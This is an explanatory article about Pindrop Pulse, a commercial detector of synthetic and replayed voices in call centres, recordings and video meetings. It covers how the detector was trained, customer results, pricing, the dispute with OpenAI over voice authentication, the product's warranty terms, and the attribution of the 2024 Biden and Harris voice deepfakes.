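# Pindrop Pulse: detecting synthetic voices in calls, recordings and meetings

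## The company, its products and how the detector works

Pindrop Pulse is software that assesses whether a voice on a phone call comes from a live person or a machine. Pindrop, a privately held security company in Atlanta, sells it to call centres and has extended it to uploaded recordings and video meetings. Pulse is designed to detect synthetic voices, or voice deepfakes, meaning speech that software has generated or altered to sound like a person, whether or not it copies a particular one.

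### The company and its products

Vijay Balasubramaniyan, Paul Judge and Mustaque Ahamad founded Pindrop in 2011. Before Pulse, the company helped banks, insurers and retailers work out who was calling them. In a 2018 talk, Balasubramaniyan, the chief executive, described the evidence a call offers: the background sound on the line, the caller's voice, and how the phone number is used, such as how often calls come from it. Pindrop's Passport product uses this kind of evidence to authenticate callers, and its Protect product uses it to score calls for fraud risk.

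Pindrop launched Pulse on 20 February 2024 as an add-on to Passport and Protect (Pindrop, 2024). AWS Marketplace's sales listing, *Pindrop Anti-Fraud and Authentication Platform*, prices a year of fraud scoring or caller authentication at $250,000 for up to a million calls, or $300,000 with deepfake detection. On 15 August 2024, Pindrop released a preview of Pulse Inspect, which checks audio files (Pindrop, 2024). In *Announcing Pindrop® Pulse for Meetings in Preview*, Shahbuddin (2025) announced a beta of Pulse for Meetings, which is for video calls, on 28 April 2025. Pindrop made it generally available on 19 November 2025 (Pindrop, 2025).

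BotStopper, a later offshoot, runs without Passport or Protect. According to AWS Marketplace, it assesses whether a caller is human or machine, and may also check the voice against a list of known, registered AI voices. The list matters because a synthetic voice is not proof of fraud, since customers can now have AI agents make calls for them. In October 2026, Pindrop published an article on detecting the voices of one such agent, Meta's Muse.

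### Four kinds of attack

Pindrop's launch release names four kinds of audio that Pulse should catch: replayed voices, speech synthesis, automated voice chatbots and real-time voice conversion.

In a replay attack, the fraudster plays back a recording of the real customer. The voice is not synthetic, so only signs of the playback can reveal the fraud. This is why Pindrop calls its method liveness detection, which means judging whether audio comes from a live human speaker rather than a machine or a replayed recording. In speech synthesis, the fraudster types the answers and a text-to-speech (TTS) engine speaks them, often in a voice cloned from a short recording. A voice chatbot composes the replies itself, so one person can run many calls at once.

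With real-time voice conversion, the fraudster talks normally while software changes the voice into someone else's, so the conversation keeps a human rhythm. Biometric Update's *Maker confesses to Biden audio deepfakes flagged by Pindrop* warned that such tools reduce the artefacts and pauses that make other synthetic speech easier to spot.

Voice authentication alone is a weak defence against a good clone. It compares the caller's voice with an earlier recording of the customer and accepts the caller if the two are similar enough. Cloning engines are designed to produce that similarity, so a better clone gets a better match. Chen, Khoury and colleagues at Pindrop wrote in *Pindrop Labs’ Submission to the ASVspoof 2021 Challenge* that synthetic speech can deceive state-of-the-art speaker verification systems. In *Pindrop® Pulse for Audio Deepfake Detection*, the company's launch article,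 Gupta (2024) distinguishes whether the caller is a real human from whether it is the right human. Each check covers a gap in the other. For example, a live impostor using an unaltered voice should pass a liveness test but fail authentication.

### From labelled speech to a verdict

In NPR's *Using AI to detect AI-generated deepfakes can work for audio*, Sarah Barrington, a forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes the usual way to build a detector. Researchers collect real and fake speech, convert each clip into numbers, and use a computer to find patterns that separate the two groups. A computer can easily detect some differences that people cannot hear.

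Pindrop researchers Chen, Kumar and colleagues published a full example of a detector in 2020, in *Generalization Of Audio Deepfake Detection*. They started with 25,380 labelled clips from ASVspoof, a series of public challenges in spotting synthetic speech that began in 2015. Their software takes a 30-millisecond slice of each clip every 10 milliseconds and measures the energy in 60 frequency bands, so two seconds of speech become a grid of 200 columns by 60 rows. A neural network condenses the grid into 256 numbers, which the researchers call a spoofing embedding, and a much smaller network turns the embedding into a score.

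Two choices in the training were meant to stop the network from memorising its examples. One was to blank out a random block of neighbouring frequency bands, up to 12 at a time, so that the network could not depend on a flaw in any single place. The other was a stricter penalty for near misses, the large margin cosine loss. For every clip the network computes two similarities between −1 and 1: c₁ to the correct class (say, real) and c₂ to the wrong one (synthetic). The penalty is

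log(1 + exp(s(c₂ − c₁ + m))),

with s = 10 and a margin m = 0.35. If c₁ is 0.6 and c₂ is 0.4, the network has the right answer. Without the margin its penalty would be about 0.13, and training would largely leave the clip alone. With the margin the penalty is 1.70, so training keeps pushing real and synthetic speech apart until the gap comfortably exceeds 0.35.

A detector labels audio synthetic when its score exceeds a set threshold. Suppose a call centre takes 10,000 calls, of which 100 are synthetic. At one threshold, the detector wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 genuine callers (a false-positive rate of 1%) and misses 10 of the 100 synthetic calls (a false-negative rate of 10%). More than half of its 189 alarms concern genuine callers, because genuine calls far outnumber synthetic ones. A higher threshold might cut the false alarms to 20 but let 25 synthetic calls through, so the call centre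 has to decide which kind of error is worse.

These numbers are invented, but the two rates do differ in practice. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026), a report by a competitor, lists Pindrop's rates on the October 2026 Podonos leaderboard as 6.2% and 3.7%. Changing the threshold can also change the number of errors. In an NPR test, a rival product, AI Voice Detector, got 20 of 84 clips wrong when it treated any score of 60% or more as synthetic. After an interview with NPR, the company began calling scores between 20% and 80% inconclusive. Most clips' scores stayed the same, but errors fell to five, with 32 clips left undecided. Pulse Inspect also lets customers adjust the threshold, so an accuracy figure means little without the setting used to produce it.

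Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false positive and false negative rates are equal. It is useful for comparing detectors, but a customer running one at a fixed threshold will usually see a false positive rate that differs from the false negative rate.

### Why an unseen engine is harder

An unseen engine is a speech generator absent from the detector's training data. Pindrop calls an attack that uses one a "zero-day" attack. The network can learn only the flaws in its training examples, and a new engine's speech may not have them. Pindrop advertises detection rates of 99% for familiar engines and 90% for unseen ones, according to Gupta's article.

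In the 2020 experiment, the detector's accuracy varied widely by generation method. The training data covered six methods, and the test included eleven others. The equal error rate was 1.81% over the whole test, but ranged from 0.02% to 6.19% for individual methods. The rate for the hardest method had been 12.78% before the researchers added the margin and the frequency masking.

Recording conditions mattered more than most changes of engine. Chen and colleagues tested the same network on clips with added noise and echo, and on clips they had played through an internet phone service, which halved the sampling rate to 8,000 samples per second. They then retrained the network with this kind of audio included.

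| Training audio | Original test clips | Noisy test clips | Phone test clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original clips only | 1.81% | 20.43% | 8.70% |
| With noise and echo added | 1.64% | 5.34% | 8.21% |
| With phone audio added as well | 1.26% | 5.32% | 2.62% |

These figures are equal error rates. A detector trained only on clean speech performed poorly on noisy speech, but the right training data recovered most of the lost accuracy. This helps a company that has long had access to call-centre audio, provided it knows in advance what conditions to expect.

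For the 2021 challenge, Pindrop entered a combination of three networks, the 2020 design and two variations on it, again trained on data from the 2019 challenge. The deepfake track used several kinds of audio compression and more than 100 speech generators, by the count in *A Comprehensive Survey with Critical Analysis for Deepfake Speech Detection* (Pham, Lam and colleagues, 2024). The system's equal error rate was 16.05%, or about one error in six, compared with 1.26% for a similar detector on an earlier test. The rate rose mainly because the test had changed. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that the system was "still not generalizing well" on the deepfake track and proposed training on more types of compression.

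*Audio Deepfake Detection* (2023), a survey of the field, describes sharp drops in performance outside the laboratory as a common weakness of detectors, and cites the 2020 Pindrop paper among the attempts to fix it. Detectors also become less reliable over time. On the Podonos leaderboard, nine of eleven freely downloadable detectors scored between 48% and 63% on current voices, where guessing would give 50%. Selvarajan and colleagues attribute the low scores to outdated training data. Their company sells an alternative, but the explanation fits Pindrop's own results.

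Gupta's article also says that Pindrop has been among the top performers in ASVspoof since 2017. The record only partly supports this. Pindrop's researchers report that its 2019 entry had the lowest error of any single system, but the survey by Pham and colleagues lists a combination of models as the overall winner. For 2021, the organisers' paper, *ASVspoof 2021* (2021), kept the teams anonymous, so its rankings do not show where Pindrop placed.

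### The public account and the published research

Pindrop's marketing describes the detector in terms of a "fakeprint", which Gupta defines as a "unit-vector low-rank mathematical representation" of the artefacts that separate machine speech from human speech. This is a short list of numbers, scaled to a standard length. The 2020 system also produces such a list, a 256-number embedding that it scales to a standard length before the final classification. The fakeprint is probably a trade name for a descendant of that embedding. The timing also matches, since the older network was trained on two-second chunks and Pindrop advertises on its product page a liveness score that updates every two seconds. Each score comes with a reason code, and the caller does not need to record a voice sample beforehand.

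Pindrop's executives prefer to explain the technology in terms of anatomy. Gupta told NPR that the algorithm, among other things, works out what vocal tract would be needed to produce a sound. The company nicknamed one fraudster "Giraffe Man" because only a person with a seven-foot neck could have made his sequence of sounds. In *Imitation Game Over?*, Contreras's article for the business magazine Inc., Balasubramaniyan said that people developed an overbite over 10,000 years of eating soft food, and with it natural ways of channelling sound that machines still struggle to copy.

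Synthetic voices can be detected by estimating the speaker's vocal tract and looking for impossible anatomy. An academic detector that does this caught 99.5% of the fakes, all but one, according to the paper's abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Detecting Deepfake Audio by Modeling the Human Acoustic Tract*. That implies a test with only about 200 fakes. The detectors in Pindrop's papers instead learn whatever cues separate the labelled examples, without explicitly modelling a throat or jaw. Some of those cues may still reflect anatomy. Pulse may also contain a separate vocal-tract component that Pindrop has kept out of its papers.

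Balasubramaniyan also likes to cite the 8,000 samples of a voice that a phone line carries every second, "so there are 8,000 times a machine can get it wrong," as he told Contreras. That is the ordinary sampling rate of telephone audio and isn't specific to Pulse. The 2020 system takes only 100 measurements a second and gives one score for the whole clip.

Pindrop's later papers mostly concern source attribution, estimating which speech generator produced a recording. The company did this publicly in January 2024, when Balasubramaniyan (2024), in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall*, named ElevenLabs as the likely source of a call that imitated President Biden's voice. Klein, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Source Tracing of Audio Deepfake Systems*, tried to identify an engine's components instead of the engine itself. A typical engine has an acoustic model, which plans the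 sound, and a vocoder, which renders it as a waveform. New engines often reuse existing components, so a system that recognises those components can provide some information about an engine that was not in its training data.

The researchers compared three detectors: a network like the 2020 one, another built on the pre-trained speech model wav2vec 2.0, and a third built on Whisper, a speech-recognition model. On audio from 52 text-to-speech systems, the first did best when they trained the whole network for the task. It scored 93.3% at identifying vocoders and 82.3% at identifying acoustic models, using a measure (F1) that counts both missed and mistaken identifications. When they attached a small classifier to an existing real-or-fake detector, the same design scored only 26.5% and 12.0%. A network trained to tell real speech from fake evidently discards much of the information that distinguishes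 one fake from another. The researchers still called the attached classifier "much safer for models that run in production", because it doesn't change the existing detector's behaviour.

Klein, Tak and Khoury (2025), in *Open-Set Source Tracing of Audio Deepfake Systems*, then tested whether a system could detect that a clip came from an engine absent from its training data. They used 43 such engines. At a setting that recognised 95% of clips from familiar engines as familiar, their best version misclassified 8.3% of clips from unseen engines as familiar. The error was 1.7% when the unseen engine used voices absent from the training data and 48.5% when it used voices in that data, because the network had partly learned to recognise speakers instead of engines. Every clip in the test was synthetic, so the result does not measure how well Pindrop tells real speech from fake.

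None of this establishes how Pulse works today. Pindrop has not said which network design Pulse uses, which engines it trains on, where it sets the default threshold, how it derives the reason codes, or how much any vocal-tract analysis contributes to the score. The figures Pindrop has given are hard to reconcile. Gupta's article describes testing the technology on 20 million audio samples from more than 120 voice-generating systems, while Pindrop's Pulse Inspect release describes training on more than 20 million utterances from over 350 tools. If the two collections overlap, the company's internal accuracy figures could be based partly on speech used to train the detector.

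## Pulse on live calls to banks and other call centres

### From the automated menu to the agent

When a customer phones a bank that uses Pindrop, an automated menu usually answers, and the software starts scoring the call immediately. A bank with all three products (Passport, Protect and Pulse) receives five scores between 0 and 100, which Pindrop (2024) defines in its Pulse warranty terms.

Passport produces a voice authentication score, based on the voice enrolled for that phone number, and a broader authentication score that also uses the caller's device and behaviour. Protect adds a spoofing score, which estimates how likely it is that the caller ID is fake, and an overall fraud score. FICO Marketplace's sales listing *Pindrop® Protect* includes "consortium intelligence" among the inputs to Protect's risk score. This is information about confirmed fraudsters that Pindrop collects across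 all its customers.

Pulse contributes the liveness score. A high score means that the voice probably belongs to a live person. According to Pindrop, Pulse needed two seconds of audio during beta testing and responded in 150 milliseconds, so a score could be ready before the caller finished explaining why they called. Pindrop also advertises that the score updates every two seconds, which matters because a fraudster could speak normally to the phone menu and turn on voice-conversion software only when an agent answers. If a caller presses keys without speaking, Pulse has nothing to analyse until an agent answers.

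The agent sees the results on screen. At Michigan State University Federal Credit Union (MSUFCU), they appear in a panel within the agents' usual call software, made by Five9. In Computer Weekly's *US bank FNBO uses Pindrop to tackle voice fraud, deepfakes*, Steve Furlong, director of fraud management at First National Bank of Omaha (FNBO), says agents can skip the security questions and the one-time passcode if the fraud scores are low and the authentication scores are high. Risky calls go to agents who specialise in fraud and still ask the security questions. Ordinary agents no longer have to spot fraud themselves, and Furlong says they complain to the IT team as soon as the scores stop appearing.

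Each company using Pulse decides what a low liveness score triggers, using Pindrop's built-in policies or its own rules. One large American life insurer used to ask suspected synthetic callers for further proof of identity. According to Pindrop's *Fortune 500 Insurer Detects 97% of Deepfakes and Stops Synthetic Voice Attacks*, the insurer now refuses to authenticate these callers and sends their calls to its fraud team. It also stops them from enrolling a voice, since a fraudster who enrolled a synthetic voice under a customer's name could later use it to pass the voice check. Strict rules like these make false alarms more serious, because a genuine customer ends up with fraud investigators.

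### What customers have reported

FNBO tested Pulse before its launch and put it into service in late 2024. Furlong told Computer Weekly that deepfakes had not worried him two years earlier, but that the bank found it was receiving deepfake calls once it began working with Pindrop. During the beta, he asked a member of his team to make a convincing deepfake to use against the system, which took minutes. Computer Weekly does not report whether Pulse caught it. After the full launch, Furlong said, attacks arrived "at an expected rate, enough to notice". He did not say how many attacks Pulse caught or how many genuine callers it flagged.

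Pindrop's published figures for FNBO concern Passport and Protect. Pindrop's *How FNBO Saved 8.5 Million Minutes in Handle Time* reports that the bank's use of one-time passwords fell by 75% and its losses from account takeovers by 16%. The 8.5 million minutes come from saving an average of 30 seconds on each of 17 million calls a year.

Two unnamed insurers have provided results for Pulse itself. In the life insurer's two-month trial in late 2024, Pulse detected 97% of deepfakes. Pindrop does not say how many there were or how many genuine callers Pulse flagged. The insurer had not had a deepfake attack in its call centre before, so its own staff may have made most of the test calls. Between January and March 2025, Pulse helped block 68 attempts to enrol a synthetic voice and 141 attempts to authenticate with one.

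The same insurer received a call from a voice that introduced itself as "Jamie". It asked for a particular insurance agent, learned that the agent had left, and got the phone number of the agent's former agency instead. The voice made small talk for more than four minutes and the employee suspected nothing, but Pulse flagged it as synthetic. Jamie did not try to get into anyone's account, and the fraud team thought that someone might be testing a voice chatbot or studying the insurer's procedures.

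At the second insurer, a larger company that deployed Pulse in September 2024, the software raised alerts on 0.68% of calls, according to Pindrop. From January to July 2025, it stopped 10,487 calls from leading to enrolment. Pindrop also reports "1 non-live fraud case in 94 calls". Pindrop presumably means that investigators found one fraud for every 94 calls that the Pulse policies sent them. The figure can hardly refer to all calls, because one in 94 is 1.06%, which is higher than the alert rate.

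On that reading, the alerts were useful, but most did not identify fraud. Pindrop puts the usual fraud rate in insurance at one in 4,359 calls, so fraud was about 46 times as common among the selected calls. The other 93 callers may have included customers using AI agents and real people whom Pulse misjudged. The 10,487 blocked enrolments are therefore not a count of fraudsters.

Pindrop's estimate of how common synthetic callers are has a similar problem. Pindrop's *Michigan State University Federal Credit Union Cuts Authentication Time in Half* reports more than 200,000 synthetic calls among 21 million in 30 days, or about one in 105. But a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would flag one call in 100 even if every caller were human. Pindrop's chief product officer, Rahul Sood, put the company's rate at "less than 1 percent" in Biometric Update's *Pindrop claims up to 99% accuracy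 detecting synthetic voice fraud*. Unless the rate is far below 1% on live calls, a large share of the 200,000 flagged calls came from real people.

MSUFCU has the most detailed results of any customer that has allowed Pindrop to name it. The credit union introduced Passport and Protect in August 2024. Pindrop's *One Year Later* credits Protect with identifying more than 220 fraudulent calls and avoiding $2.57 million of fraud exposure, and describes cases of identity theft and of fraud by account holders themselves. It says the credit union also found deepfakes, but gives no number and does not list Pulse among the products used. American Banker's *Michigan credit union blocks fraud with deepfake detection* instead attributes the $2.57 million to catching deepfake calls. That is probably wrong, since Pindrop would have good reason to credit deepfake detection with the whole sum if it could.

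The $2.57 million is also an estimate of potential losses, and there is no earlier figure to compare it with. Colleen Cole, who runs the credit union's member service centre, told American Banker that it previously had no good way to measure fraud exposure from calls. The time savings have a clearer baseline, since agents used to spend 90 seconds checking a caller's identity and Passport cut that by 58 seconds.

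HealthEquity, which administers health savings accounts, reports the largest fall in fraud. Its head of fraud, Ajit Gaddam, says in Pindrop's *90% Drop in Fraud and a Smoother CX* that phone fraud fell by more than 90% in a year. The share of callers whose profile matched in the automated menu rose from 31% to 71% within a month of HealthEquity introducing Passport. The case study attributes the results to the platform as a whole and doesn't mention Pulse. HealthEquity also reports fewer attempts at targeted voice fraud, so some of the fall may be due to fewer attacks rather than better detection.

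### Prices and platforms

On AWS Marketplace, adding deepfake detection to either Protect or Passport raises the yearly list price by $50,000 for up to a million calls, or five cents a call. The separate usage rate for Pulse is ten cents a call, compared with 30 cents for fraud scoring or authentication. BotStopper, the standalone product, costs $250,000 a year. The marketplace lists no bundle of Passport, Protect and Pulse, but buying both Passport and Protect, with deepfake detection on only one of them, would cost $550,000 a year for a million calls. At five cents a call, Pulse would add $850,000 a year for a bank with FNBO's 17 million calls, though large buyers can negotiate a private offer.

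Pindrop increasingly sells through the companies that supply call-centre software. Its partnership with Five9 dates from 2021, and Pindrop's *Trending research + insights* lists a January 2026 article on building its authentication and fraud detection into NiCE's CXone platform. Zoom Contact Center, Zoom's customer-service software, followed in 2026. Biometric Update's *Zoom expands Pindrop deepfake detection to customer service* reports that Zoom is adding Passport and Protect, and a Zoom executive said the integration includes real-time deepfake detection. Such integrations spare a call centre much of the work of getting the scores onto agents' screens.

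### The dispute over voice authentication

Banks began using voiceprints for wealthy clients more than a decade ago, typically asking them to say a set phrase. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (29 March 2024) described Voice Engine, a model that could imitate a speaker from a single 15-second sample. OpenAI did not release the model widely, and it recommended "phasing out voice based authentication" for bank accounts and other sensitive information. Many people have 15 seconds of speech online, and a voice is harder to change than a password once someone has copied it.

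In the same post, however, OpenAI proposed that cloning services use voice authentication to confirm that speakers had knowingly supplied their voices.

Two weeks later, Pindrop's head of research, Khoury (2024), replied in *Accurately Detect Deepfakes from OpenAI’s Voice Engine*. He accused OpenAI of causing "unnecessary fear and panic" on the basis of 17 published audio samples. He conceded that synthetic speech can fool some voice checks, but argued that a bank could keep using voice safely if it also checked for liveness and relied on other factors, such as the caller's device. He supported this with a test in which Pulse caught 98% of speech from an earlier OpenAI engine.

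The alternatives to voice authentication also have weaknesses. Pindrop's data, cited in the FNBO case study, suggest that fraudsters answer security questions correctly more than half the time, while genuine customers forget the answers 20–40% of the time. CX Today's *OpenAI Warns Businesses to Phase Out Voice-Based Authentication* describes Pindrop research in which fraudsters used synthetic voices to change customers' email addresses, which could let them intercept one-time passwords. A bank that drops voice authentication therefore needs something better than security questions. But the same research also found that synthetic voices were already getting past checks in automated menus, which supports OpenAI's warning against voice authentication.

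OpenAI repeated its recommendation in *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (June 2024). According to Associated Press' *Sam Altman says financial industry faces a massive ‘fraud crisis’* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference on 22 July 2025 that it was "crazy" that some institutions still accepted voiceprints, because AI had "fully defeated" them. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, replied that new ways of verifying people were something "we can think about partnering on", but did not tell banks to stop using voice.

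Both companies have products to sell. Biometric Update's *Altman denounces voice, face biometrics, prophecies intelligence too cheap to meter* noted that Altman was also promoting World, an identity system he had helped develop. Pindrop sells both voice authentication and the detector meant to protect it.

Two days after Altman's remarks, Shahbuddin (2025) wrote in *AI Has Broken Trust. Here's How We're Rebuilding It* that Altman was right, but blamed "single-factor trust" rather than voice biometrics. By then the two companies agreed that a spoken phrase should not be enough to move money, but still disagreed about whether a voice match is worth keeping as one check among several.

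Suppose, for illustration, that a cloned voice passes the voice check 90% of the time and that Pulse misses 10% of clones. If the errors are independent, 9% of clones get past both checks, compared with 10% if Pulse were the only check. The voice match adds very little protection against clones, and nearly all the protection comes from Pulse and the other factors. The match is still useful against impostors who use their own voices, and it spares genuine customers a round of questions. Pindrop's position is reasonable for those purposes, but its safety against clones depends on how often Pulse misses them.

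The other factors are vulnerable too. PYMNTS's *Banks Rethink Identity Checks as AI Fakes Voices and Faces* (2026) warns that AI is learning to imitate customers' behaviour as well as their voices and faces, including by typing at an ordinary pace. One response is to keep checking throughout the conversation. *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations* (McConvey, 2026) names Pindrop among the companies adding continuous detection of fraud and AI agents.

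### The Pulse warranty

On 22 May 2024, Pindrop (2024) announced that it would reimburse customers for some of the fraud that Pulse misses, up to $1 million. The warranty costs nothing extra, but it is open only to customers in the United States and Canada with a three-year subscription to Passport, Protect and Pulse together.

It covers fraud in which the caller plays recordings of a real account holder or uses AI to impersonate one. An invented voice like Jamie's would not normally qualify. Pindrop also pays only if none of the five scores gave a warning:

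| Score | Product | Range the warranty requires | What a score outside the range suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Passport | 50–100 | Voice, device and behaviour are a poor match |
| Voice authentication | Passport | 50–100 | The voice is a poor match |
| Spoofing | Protect | 0–80 | The caller ID may be fake |
| Liveness | Pulse | 70–100 | The voice may be synthetic or replayed |
| Fraud | Protect | 0–70 | The call is risky overall |

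Under the terms, even one score outside its range counts as a warning to the customer, and Pindrop owes nothing. The phone number must also have an enrolled voice profile when the call arrives, which excludes a fraudster calling from an unknown phone. The warranty therefore covers the rare but dangerous case in which a fraudster with a synthetic voice appears to be calling from an enrolled number and passes every check.

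The customer must keep a recording of the call, follow written fraud policies and install Pindrop's updates. It must discover the fraud within six months and file a claim within ten business days of first suspecting it. The ten-day deadline is tight because Pindrop (2025) accepts a claim only after the customer has investigated, ruled out fraud by the account holder and refunded the money. The customer must also exhaust every other way of recovering the funds. Pindrop reimburses the refund but not the cost of the investigation or any lost business.

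The cap depends on the yearly number of calls in the subscription. It is $100,000 for up to 10 million calls, $250,000 for up to 50 million, $500,000 for up to 100 million and $1 million above that. The cap applies to all claims combined during the subscription term, normally three years. At list prices, a customer with a million calls a year would pay $1.65 million for the three products over three years and could recover at most $100,000.

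Suppose a credit union with eight million calls a year meets all the conditions. A fraudster takes over a member's phone number, calls with a clone of the member's voice and transfers $40,000. The call scores 58 for authentication, 81 for voice authentication, 35 for spoofing, 88 for liveness and 42 for fraud, all within the required ranges. The credit union refunds the member, fails to recover the money and files a claim, including the recording, six business days after first suspecting fraud. Pindrop should pay the full $40,000, leaving $60,000 for any other claims during the term.

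Now suppose the liveness score was 62 and everything else was the same. If the credit union had set its own alert to go off only below 50, the agent would have seen no alert. Pindrop would still pay nothing, because any liveness score below 70 counts as a warning under the warranty.

The warranty's terms forbid customers from publicising their claims, so outsiders cannot tell how often Pindrop has paid. Pindrop can also change or withdraw the warranty at any time.

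## Checking recordings and video meetings

The call-centre version of Pulse works during the call. Pulse Inspect applies the same technology to recordings, and Pulse for Meetings extends it to video calls, where both the face and the voice can be fake.

### Uploaded recordings

Users of Pulse Inspect log in to a web page, upload an audio or video file and get a verdict within seconds, as Shahbuddin explained in *Combat Deepfakes with Pindrop® Pulse Inspect* (2024). Organisations with many files can send them in batches through an API, which connects their own software to Pindrop's. Inspect analyses only the soundtrack of a video, so a clip with a fake face and a real voice would pass.

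Inspect accepts phone audio and the higher-quality audio common on social media, which has 44,100 samples per second. Phone audio contains nothing above 4,000 hertz, so a detector that relied on higher frequencies would fail on a voicemail.

Pindrop advertises 99% accuracy for Inspect. The software scores every four seconds of a recording separately and shows which segments are probably synthetic. Suppose a forger replaces eight seconds of a genuine two-minute speech, so that two of the recording's 30 segments are synthetic. If each real segment scores 0.05 and each synthetic one 0.95, the average for the file is 0.11, and the file would pass as real at almost any threshold. The separate scores show an analyst which eight seconds to compare with another recording of the speech.

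Scoring by segment also creates more chances for error. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of real segments, and the errors are independent, a genuine two-minute recording has a 26% chance of at least one false flag. One flagged segment is a reason to listen again, but it doesn't prove tampering. The detector may also miss very short edits, because a replaced word lasting a third of a second fills only about 8% of a segment.

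Pindrop designed Inspect for fact-checkers, news organisations, social media companies, governments, nonprofits and corporate security teams. YouMail, which blocks robocalls, built Inspect's API into its screening system. Pindrop says the two companies had worked together for seven months before that, including on an analysis of robocalls from more than a thousand political candidates in 2024.

Another early adopter was TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit that the AI researcher Oren Etzioni founded to identify deepfakes during the 2024 elections. In Pindrop's launch release, Etzioni said a "comprehensive evaluation" had found Pindrop's audio detection more accurate than the alternatives. The release includes no figures from the evaluation, and TrueMedia was already a Pindrop partner.

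TrueMedia analysed more than 60,000 images, videos and audio clips in less than a year, according to its closure notice, *We're shutting down our deepfake detector and open-sourcing our technology* (2025). The online service closed after 13 January 2025. The technology news site GeekWire reported that Etzioni gave the high cost of running it as one reason. Two weeks later, TrueMedia made its code and its own detection models freely available, including for commercial use (*Open source release*, 2025). Georgetown University has since taken over the project, and in December 2026 TrueMedia was accepting requests to try a beta version. Its description of the revived project does not mention Pindrop.

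Pindrop may no longer sell Inspect as a separate product. It was still updating Shahbuddin's article about Inspect in September 2025, but by December 2026 the product's old web address led to *Detect deepfakes and impersonation in virtual meetings*, a Pindrop sales page for Pulse for Meetings that doesn't mention Inspect. Pindrop may still offer file checking through its API or by private agreement.

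### Naming the engine behind a recording

Confirming which engine generated a synthetic voice is much harder than confirming that the voice is fake, as two political recordings from 2024 show. Source attribution requires choosing among hundreds of engines instead of between two answers, and the right engine may not be on the list.

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, 9,581 automated calls used an imitation of President Biden's voice to urge Democrats to save their votes for November. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million (FCC, *Forfeiture Order*, 2024).

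Pindrop's researchers removed the silence and background noise from a 39-second recording of the call, reduced it to phone quality and divided the speech into 155 quarter-second pieces. They scored each piece from 0 for synthetic to 1 for authentic. The score fell below their threshold of 0.3 after two seconds and stayed there, indicating that the voice was synthetic.

Pindrop compared the recording with speech from 122 text-to-speech (TTS) systems to identify the engine that produced it. Balasubramaniyan reported a 99% likelihood that the source was ElevenLabs "or a TTS system using similar components". That qualification considerably weakens the claim, because engines often share components.

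Balasubramaniyan also reported that ElevenLabs' own detection tool had put the probability at 84%. That result depended on Pindrop's cleaning of the audio. Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024) ran the same tool for their Bloomberg article, *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs...*, and got 2% on a copy from the New Hampshire attorney general's office and 84% on Pindrop's cleaned copy.

In *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing*, Tuquero (2024) tested four free detectors for the fact-checking site PolitiFact and also got 2% from the attorney general's copy. The tool seems to need the original file rather than a phone recording, so the low score is poor evidence against ElevenLabs. But the 84% doesn't independently support Pindrop's conclusion either.

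The best confirmation came from Paul Carpenter, the New Orleans magician who made the recording. According to NBC News' *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (2024), he demonstrated his method to reporters and said that he had used ElevenLabs, that the job took less than 20 minutes and cost $1, and that Kramer had hired him. He also shared what he said was the original audio file, payment records showing that he received $150, and a message from ElevenLabs closing his account.

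ElevenLabs said it deactivated the account associated with the call, according to the Californian broadcaster KION, so Pindrop's attribution was almost certainly right. The FCC's order also names ElevenLabs, but its footnote cites Pindrop's article and the NBC report, so it adds no separate evidence.

The second recording was a parody video with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, then vice president, which Elon Musk reposted on X on 26 July 2024. It had more than 133 million views by the end of the month. Gupta (2024), in *VP Harris Deepfake Raises Election Integrity Questions*, reported that after the researchers reduced the background music, Pulse labelled fifteen four-second segments synthetic and six not synthetic. The researchers found three clips from real Harris speeches in the video, one of which the maker had edited to loop. Labelling the whole soundtrack "synthetic" would have hidden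 that Harris had spoken some of the words, though in another context.

Gupta said the cloned voice came from TorToise, a free open-source text-to-speech system. He said the maker might have run TorToise directly or used a commercial service built on it, and that one website offering a Harris voice seemed to use it. The account that posted the video acknowledged using AI to generate her voice but did not name the system, and nobody appears to have confirmed that it was TorToise.

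In another case, about deepfakes in a public service announcement on the election, Pindrop named ElevenLabs as the most likely generator and PlayHT as "a close alternative". An investigator could misidentify the generator and still be right that the voices were synthetic. A system may also mistake a new generator for a familiar one, as happened with some clips in Pindrop's 2025 research.

Even a correct attribution identifies only the software. In the Biden case, ElevenLabs could trace the recording to a user because that user had an account with the company. Anyone can download and run TorToise, so there may be no company with a record of who used it.

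### Live video meetings

Pulse for Meetings is an app for Zoom, Microsoft Teams and Cisco's Webex, and Pindrop has said Google Meet will follow. A virtual assistant joins the meeting and analyses it as people talk. According to Webex App Hub's *Pindrop Pulse for Meetings*, Pulse can send alerts in the meeting's chat, on the assistant's tile or as notifications in the app. After the meeting, the organiser can review a timeline of events and, optionally, a recording.

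The assistant makes four kinds of check:

| Check | What it looks for | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | Synthetic or replayed voices | A live impostor using an unaltered voice |
| Video | AI-generated avatars and swapped faces | An impostor with the camera off |
| Voice match | A voice that differs from the expected person's in earlier meetings | Anyone whose voice it has not heard before |
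| Location | High-risk or unexpected places and signs of a virtual private network (VPN) | An impostor in a plausible place |

The first two columns are based on Pindrop's descriptions, and the third is inferred from how the checks work. Unlike Inspect, the meetings product examines video as well as audio. The location check can also cast suspicion on honest people, since many use a VPN for work or privacy.

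Pindrop markets the product for meetings that lead to "access, approval, or money", such as a call in which an apparent executive orders a payment. The company also includes it in Pindrop for Hiring, a package that reviews résumés with AI and connects to companies' applicant tracking systems.

The voice match is especially useful in hiring. A skilled stand-in might take a candidate's first interview, with the candidate appearing at the second. Both are real people with unaltered voices and faces, so the audio and video checks should find nothing wrong. The voice match could reveal that they are different people, but only at the second interview, when there is an earlier voice to compare. If the stand-in attends every interview, the employer would have to run the voice match again once the new employee starts work.

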